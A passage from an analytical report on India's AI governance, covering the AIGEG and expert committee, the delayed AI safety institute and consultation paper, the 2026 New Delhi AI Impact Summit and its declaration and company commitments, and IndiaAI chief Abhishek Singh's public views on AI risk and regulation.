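The committee proposed a governance group of senior officials to set policy, a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise the group, and the safety institute to supply both with technical evidence. The institute would send them risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on whether companies were complying.

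The government created the governance group as the AIGEG, but changed parts of the drafting committee's plan. The committee had suggested the principal scientific adviser as chair, but Vaishnaw chairs the group. It had also suggested including the telecoms, competition and data protection regulators. The membership list in IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* mentions no regulator, though it includes a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

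The group must also assess AI's effect on jobs, prepare a ten-year plan for deploying AI, and sort uses of AI into those to deploy, pilot or defer, according to Tech Observer's *Centre forms AI governance body to assess job impact, frame policy*.

A minister can more easily get other ministries to act than a scientific adviser can. But Vaishnaw is also responsible for promoting the AI industry, so he will have to weigh safety warnings against his growth targets. This makes independent technical evidence more important.

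MeitY has since set up the expert committee as a standing advisory body, with members from the Indian Institutes of Technology and industry, according to Rediff's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (2026). Both bodies meant to receive the institute's evidence were therefore in place when the institute had not yet been formally constituted.

### Calls for a working institute

Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained in October 2026 that India "has not been able to produce a single AI safety benchmark till date", Business Standard reported. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Vatsa added that scientific models do not use any benchmark developed independently in India.

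His claim may be too broad if it includes tests of social bias, since academics in India have built some. It is still a fair criticism of the institute, because Indian benchmarks were part of the first job in its May 2025 mandate and a good one need not cost much. A set of dangerous requests in India's main languages, with a careful method for scoring the answers, would be useful to developers everywhere.

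Ravindran and Joshi reached a similar conclusion in September. They called India's governance framework thoughtful, but wrote that the country still needed "experts whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". This is roughly what the Guidelines asked the institute to do. Ravindran headed the committee that wrote the Guidelines, so his view is strong evidence that the institute was not yet doing this work.

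The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (1 October 2026) treated the institute as something India still lacked, 20 months after Vaishnaw had announced it. It warned that if India waited, others would define what AI safety means for the developing world, repeating the bridge argument of 2024 more urgently.

Business Standard reported no official answer to Vatsa. Shrivastava's remarks at the same conference came closest to one. Besides promising more projects, Shrivastava cited the attack on Hugging Face as a reason for proper regulation and guardrails, and said that the United States and China should not settle safety rules without India. Under the Guidelines, the institute would do much of India's technical work in talks on such rules.

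### The delayed consultation paper

On 19 December 2025, the government told the Rajya Sabha that India did not need a single AI law covering all sectors at that stage. But by late April 2026, officials expected the AIGEG to push for a unified legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, Rediff reported.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within 30 days as the basis for regulation. Rediff's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) lists its planned topics as safety and security, a "human-first approach", retraining for workers, inclusion and limits on harm. IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw calling safety the most important point and singling out deepfakes. He also argued that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal"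 approach, in which developers build legal requirements into the technology.

Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law (Mercer, 2026, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*). By then he promised the paper only in "the coming weeks". He did not explain why he had changed his position, though the summer's laboratory incidents are a likely reason.

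The 30 days ran out on 7 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was late and that the ministry had cited recent advances in AI. Developers release stronger models every few months, so the ministry could give this reason at almost any time. Officials may well have needed to rethink a draft that new models had made outdated, but a consultation paper is non-binding and easy to revise. The most important question for the safety institute is whether the paper proposes a legal power to require tests, which Vaishnaw's outline in October did not mention.

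## The 2026 India AI Impact Summit and Singh's views on AI safety

The India AI Impact Summit took place in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026 and ended less than six weeks before Singh's transfer. According to TIME, it was the fourth in a series that governments began in 2023 to coordinate their response to threats from advanced AI. But the Indian hosts focused mostly on bringing useful AI to people in poorer countries.

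### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Nidhi Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, counted how often each summit's declaration mentioned AI safety. (Nidhi Singh, a researcher at the think tank Carnegie India, is a different person from the IndiaAI chief executive.)

| Summit | Official title | Mentions of AI safety | Endorsed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 15 | 28 countries and the EU |
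| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 14 | 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | 6 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | 0 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |

A word count is a crude measure, because the declarations differ in length and governments can address safety under another name. But the shift away from safety is clear, and it began before the Indian summit. The Paris statement was mostly about sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and within months both had dropped "safety" from the names of their institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

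The Indian organisers arranged the summit around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups. India chaired every group alongside foreign co-chairs, according to a report from the Carnegie Endowment. Six of the groups dealt with skills, social inclusion, science, energy efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic growth. Ravindran chaired the seventh, on Safe and Trusted AI, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (2026), a podcast hosted by Nidhi Singh, Ravindran explained that only governments and international organisations belonged to this group.

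### What Singh did and what ministers did

Modi announced the summit in February 2025, while in France for the Paris meeting. Abhishek Singh described the preparations in Swissnex's March 2026 interview *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*. The preparations began in July 2025 and included about 600 events before the summit, some 500 of them in India. Singh said these consultations gave other countries a sense of ownership, and that this was one reason so many signed the declaration.

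The IndiaAI Mission also coordinated the official outcome documents, according to Ravindran. Singh therefore played a large part in organising the summit, and probably in setting its agenda. His role in the diplomacy is less clear. The foreign ministry published the declaration, and one of its joint secretaries was on the programme for the safety group's December meeting, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025). Vaishnaw announced the results and answered for them in public. It is also unclear who chose the word "impact" for the summit's title, although Singh often defended it.

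Singh put attendance at over 500,000, while Carnegie India put it at about 600,000. Free Malaysia Today (2026) reported that some visitors complained of chaotic entrances and exits, but it is hard to know how much of the chaos was the mission's fault.

### The declaration

On 12 February, Singh said that the declaration would come out on the 19th (Gupta, 2026, *Will create enabling environment for investments in AI*). The government released it on the 21st, with 88 endorsers (The Week, 2026). Vaishnaw had earlier expected at least 70. Late signatures raised the total to 92, which Singh and others have described as 92 countries, but India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

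Nothing in the declaration is binding. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" a series of initiatives, which they label voluntary. On security, they agreed that it "remains important" to understand the potential security aspects of AI better, and recognised the value of voluntary measures led by industry. They set no tests, risk limits or deadlines. At Bletchley Park, by contrast, governments and companies had agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release.

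It is still impressive that China, Russia, Britain and the United States all endorsed the same text. Brookings called the American signature noteworthy after the US refusal in Paris. In the same week, though, the US official Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. A government with that view could easily sign the declaration because it gave up nothing by doing so, and the weak content probably explains the wide support more generally.

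The drafters seem to have avoided the word "safety" on purpose. The working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". The group's December programme included talks on an "AI Safety Commons", which had become the "Trusted AI Commons" by February. The new wording may have helped to win American and British support, since both governments had made similar changes at home, but this is a guess.

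### The company commitments

On 19 February Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, as ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026) reported. Carnegie India counted thirteen signatories. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with four Indian developers that the mission funds: Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket. Carnegie India adds Amazon, and Singh later mentioned Tata Consultancy Services and Canada's Cohere. Two companies declined to sign, according to Ravindran, who did not name them.

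The signers made two voluntary promises. They would publish anonymised, aggregated data on how people use their systems, so that governments could see the effects on jobs and productivity. They would also test their models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect.

Fortune (2026) called these "safety commitments", but the Delhi signers promised nothing about dangerous abilities. At Seoul, by contrast, 16 companies had promised to say which severe risks they would treat as intolerable and to hold back models that they could not make safe enough. The language testing pledged at Delhi could still help with dangerous requests that a model refuses only in English. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) described the testing pledge as nonbinding but the first of its kind, and credited years of research and advocacy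 for it.

The usage pledge required little of the largest signers. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published studies of this type in 2025, so a new report from either would not show that the summit had changed anything. Data on India from a company that had never released any, or test results in languages such as Bhojpuri, would be better evidence. It is unclear whether any signer has produced these. Ravindran said in June that the organisers had kept the obligations "lightweight", and valued the headline promise to consider developing countries "regardless of how the follow-up happens".

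### The shared safety tools

One of the two things Ravindran's working group produced was a guidance note on AI governance, which 22 countries endorsed. It lists the issues that a national AI policy should address, such as regulation, skills and the provision of computing power, and lets each country decide how to address them. Ravindran said almost none of the supporters would have accepted a more prescriptive document.

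The Trusted AI Commons is a more practical project. It is meant to be a free online collection of benchmarks, testing methods and good practice, which a health ministry with little money could use to check a system before buying it. A ministry planning a medical chatbot, for instance, might find a test set in a related language, adapt the questions to local diseases, and use it to compare two suppliers' products. Few developing countries have the staff to build such tests from scratch.

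Four months after the summit, the commons had not opened. Ravindran said organisers were gathering material and would host it in India, and that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, would highlight it in its own collection. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had all supported the idea. But the commons had not received enough money to develop its own tools, so it would start by collecting other people's. This is a serious weakness, because the tests that developing countries most need often do not exist yet, and collecting existing tools can only show which tests are missing.

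A sister project on uses of AI, the Global AI Impact Commons, moved faster. According to Singh, it was live by March with more than 80 examples from 30 countries. The difference in speed fits the general pattern of the summit, though it doesn't prove the organisers' priorities, because gathering success stories is easier than building safety tests. The investment announcements fit the pattern too. Carnegie India put them at over $200 billion, most of it for data centres, and two Indian conglomerates, Reliance and Adani, together pledged about that much.

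### Whether the summit sidelined safety

Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective at advancing binding rights protections", as *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reported, and objected to mass surveillance in India. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society, thought the safety group's plan relied too much on narrow technical tools and too little on legal and social reform.

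Others were worried about the most advanced systems. At a summit session on 20 February, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, warned of a "cut-throat race" between laboratories towards superintelligence and called for a slowdown. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) summarises the session. The other speakers included the AI researcher Stuart Russell, ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, and Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD. Cormann wanted a shared system for reporting AI incidents, which might grow into an international response centre.

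This session is good evidence against the strongest version of the charge. People could discuss frontier risk in Delhi in front of ministers, and the Indian government publicised the session in Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026). One writer for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought the emphasis on cooperation and shared tools was close to a return to Bletchley Park. But the declaration included neither Cormann's reporting system nor any form of Tallinn's slowdown.

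Ravindran defended the summit in June. According to the podcast's written notes, he said more than 60% of the events and discussions concerned safety, trust and cross-border collaboration. He is vaguer in the transcript, where he says "more than 60 percent, I would say" and also includes access to AI and "related matters" in his list of topics. The figure sounds like an estimate from memory rather than a count, and it comes from the chair of the safety group. The topics are so broad that it could include sessions unrelated to safety, such as a session on cheaper GPUs for African universities.

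The figure would be weak evidence even if it were exact. There were more than 500 sessions, so 60% would be over 300, and trust plausibly came up in that many. The figure also doesn't measure what governments agreed to do about dangerous models, which was very little. A more useful count would classify the published programme by topic, with frontier risk as its own category.

Singh's better argument is that in a country where AI could improve basic health care and schooling, it would be wrong to open the conversation with a "0.0001 percent existential risk". The number seems rhetorical, and many AI researchers would put the risk far higher. His point about emphasis is still reasonable, since a health minister who has no AI to regulate yet has little use for a summit about superintelligence. But developing countries also suffer when someone uses an advanced model to attack a hospital's computers,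 and they have fewer people to repair the damage.

Ravindran came close to conceding this in the same conversation. He said recent progress in AI that finds and exploits software flaws was alarming for anyone who was complacent. He was unsure whether Indian models could help defend against such attacks, "because we did not focus on this at the beginning". On balance, the critics are right about what governments and companies signed, though it would be wrong to say that nobody in Delhi talked about safety.

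### Singh's statements on risk and regulation

Singh's public remarks on AI risk go back to at least December 2023, a month after the Bletchley Park summit, when he ran the National e-Governance Division. He told a conference in Delhi that "the biggest risk is that we may keep on doing this debate" between innovation and regulation, according to ThePrint's *Global framework required to leverage the opportunities of AI* (2023). He thought that without a global framework, a few companies or countries might end up with the technology and others would lose its benefits. Mainly to secure wider access, he wanted governments to move quickly to combine the principles they had agreed at Bletchley Park, the G7 and the G20 into "one global policy" with light regulation.

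He set out his domestic position most fully at an advertising industry event in March 2025 (Manifest Media, *For AI in India, we don't feel the need for stringent regulations*, 2025). Singh said India would regulate uses of AI and the harm they cause rather than the technology itself. He argued that existing laws could deal with deepfakes and misinformation, while a law like the EU's AI Act would burden startups with compliance costs. He compared AI to road traffic, where vehicles need certificates and drivers need licences. Regulators would similarly check AI tools for high-risk fields such as health care before use.

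In June he summed this up in Telangana Today's *India’s approach to AI regulation is pro-innovation* (2025) as "light-touch regulation" to prevent "user harm". By October he was saying that if an AI application harmed people in some sector, that sector's regulator would deal with it. His examples, reported in The Week's *To encourage innovation we chose to regulate only harm caused by AI* (2025), were the Reserve Bank of India for finance and the Indian Council of Medical Research for health. Singh also warned that early regulation might favour big technology companies over Indian ones. This is plausible, since a large company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over more customers.

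These versions conflict somewhat, because checks before use, as in the March version, can prevent harm, while a regulator who acts after an application has caused damage can only limit it. The health example is also odd, because the medical research council mainly funds and guides research, and a different body licenses medical devices.

The sector approach still has advantages. A banking regulator knows what a bad loan decision looks like and already has powers over banks. But the approach works much less well for a general model that can write malicious code or give advice on making a pathogen, because the danger isn't confined to one sector and the developer may have no customers in any regulated sector. Singh pointed to the safety institute as one of India's key mechanisms, but it could not fill this gap.

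Singh appeared on *From Safety to Impact* (2025), a December episode of the Oxford Policy Pod, a student podcast. According to its published notes, he explained why India was moving the discussion beyond the "safety" focus of the early summits, and argued for a global framework that puts responsible use ahead of restrictions on development. The students wrote the notes, so the wording may be sharper than what Singh said.

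In early 2026 Singh talked more about inequality and dependence. Before the summit he told South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026) that AI "must be the great equalizer", and that India was shaping norms on safety and fairness "from a developing-world perspective". On a podcast recorded in Davos and summarised by The American Bazaar, he repeated his warning about dependence on foreign systems and wanted an Indian model with "complete explainability". No developer can offer that yet, because even though the makers of a model trained in India would know what data went into it, they would still understand only part of how it reaches an answer.

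In March, looking ahead to the next summit in Geneva in 2027, Singh hoped for a framework for shared global computing, with money from the World Bank and other institutions. He also mentioned safe and trustworthy AI as part of the prime minister's vision, but gave no safety goal for Geneva as specific as the one for computing.

### What Singh counted as a danger

The risks Singh named in these statements were biased models, deepfakes, misinformation, fraud, loss of privacy, misuse of copyrighted work and harm to creative workers. He also treated exclusion from AI and dependence on a few foreign suppliers as dangers in themselves. Most of these problems were already affecting Indians, and a civil servant responsible for public services had good reason to put them first.

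Singh did not discuss loss of human control, biological weapons or large autonomous cyberattacks in any of these remarks. He may have done so elsewhere, perhaps in the half-hour Oxford conversation, so the omission does not show that he dismissed such risks. The national guidelines from his time in the post did list loss of control. The omission still matters because the case for relying on existing laws and sector regulators is weaker for these risks than for the harms he named.

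Singh consistently favoured light regulation aimed at preventing harm to users between 2023 and 2026. His main change was in who should regulate. In 2023 he supported "one global policy", but by 2026 he favoured sector regulators in India and voluntary initiatives abroad. This may reflect what other governments would accept more than a change of mind.

By September 2026, after Singh had left, the ministry was saying that India had no reason to slow down. This is close to Singh's position but goes further, since he had argued that strict regulation would hold back Indian developers. None of these statements addresses whether anyone should slow the development of more powerful models. A country that is behind, as India is, could keep building at full speed and still want the leading laboratories abroad to pause, since a pause would give it time to catch up and prepare its defences.

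Vaishnaw's call for a law in October departed from Singh's position, though Singh had not ruled one out. In March 2025 he had rejected EU-style rules "at this stage" and said India was "not imposing an overarching AI Act just yet".
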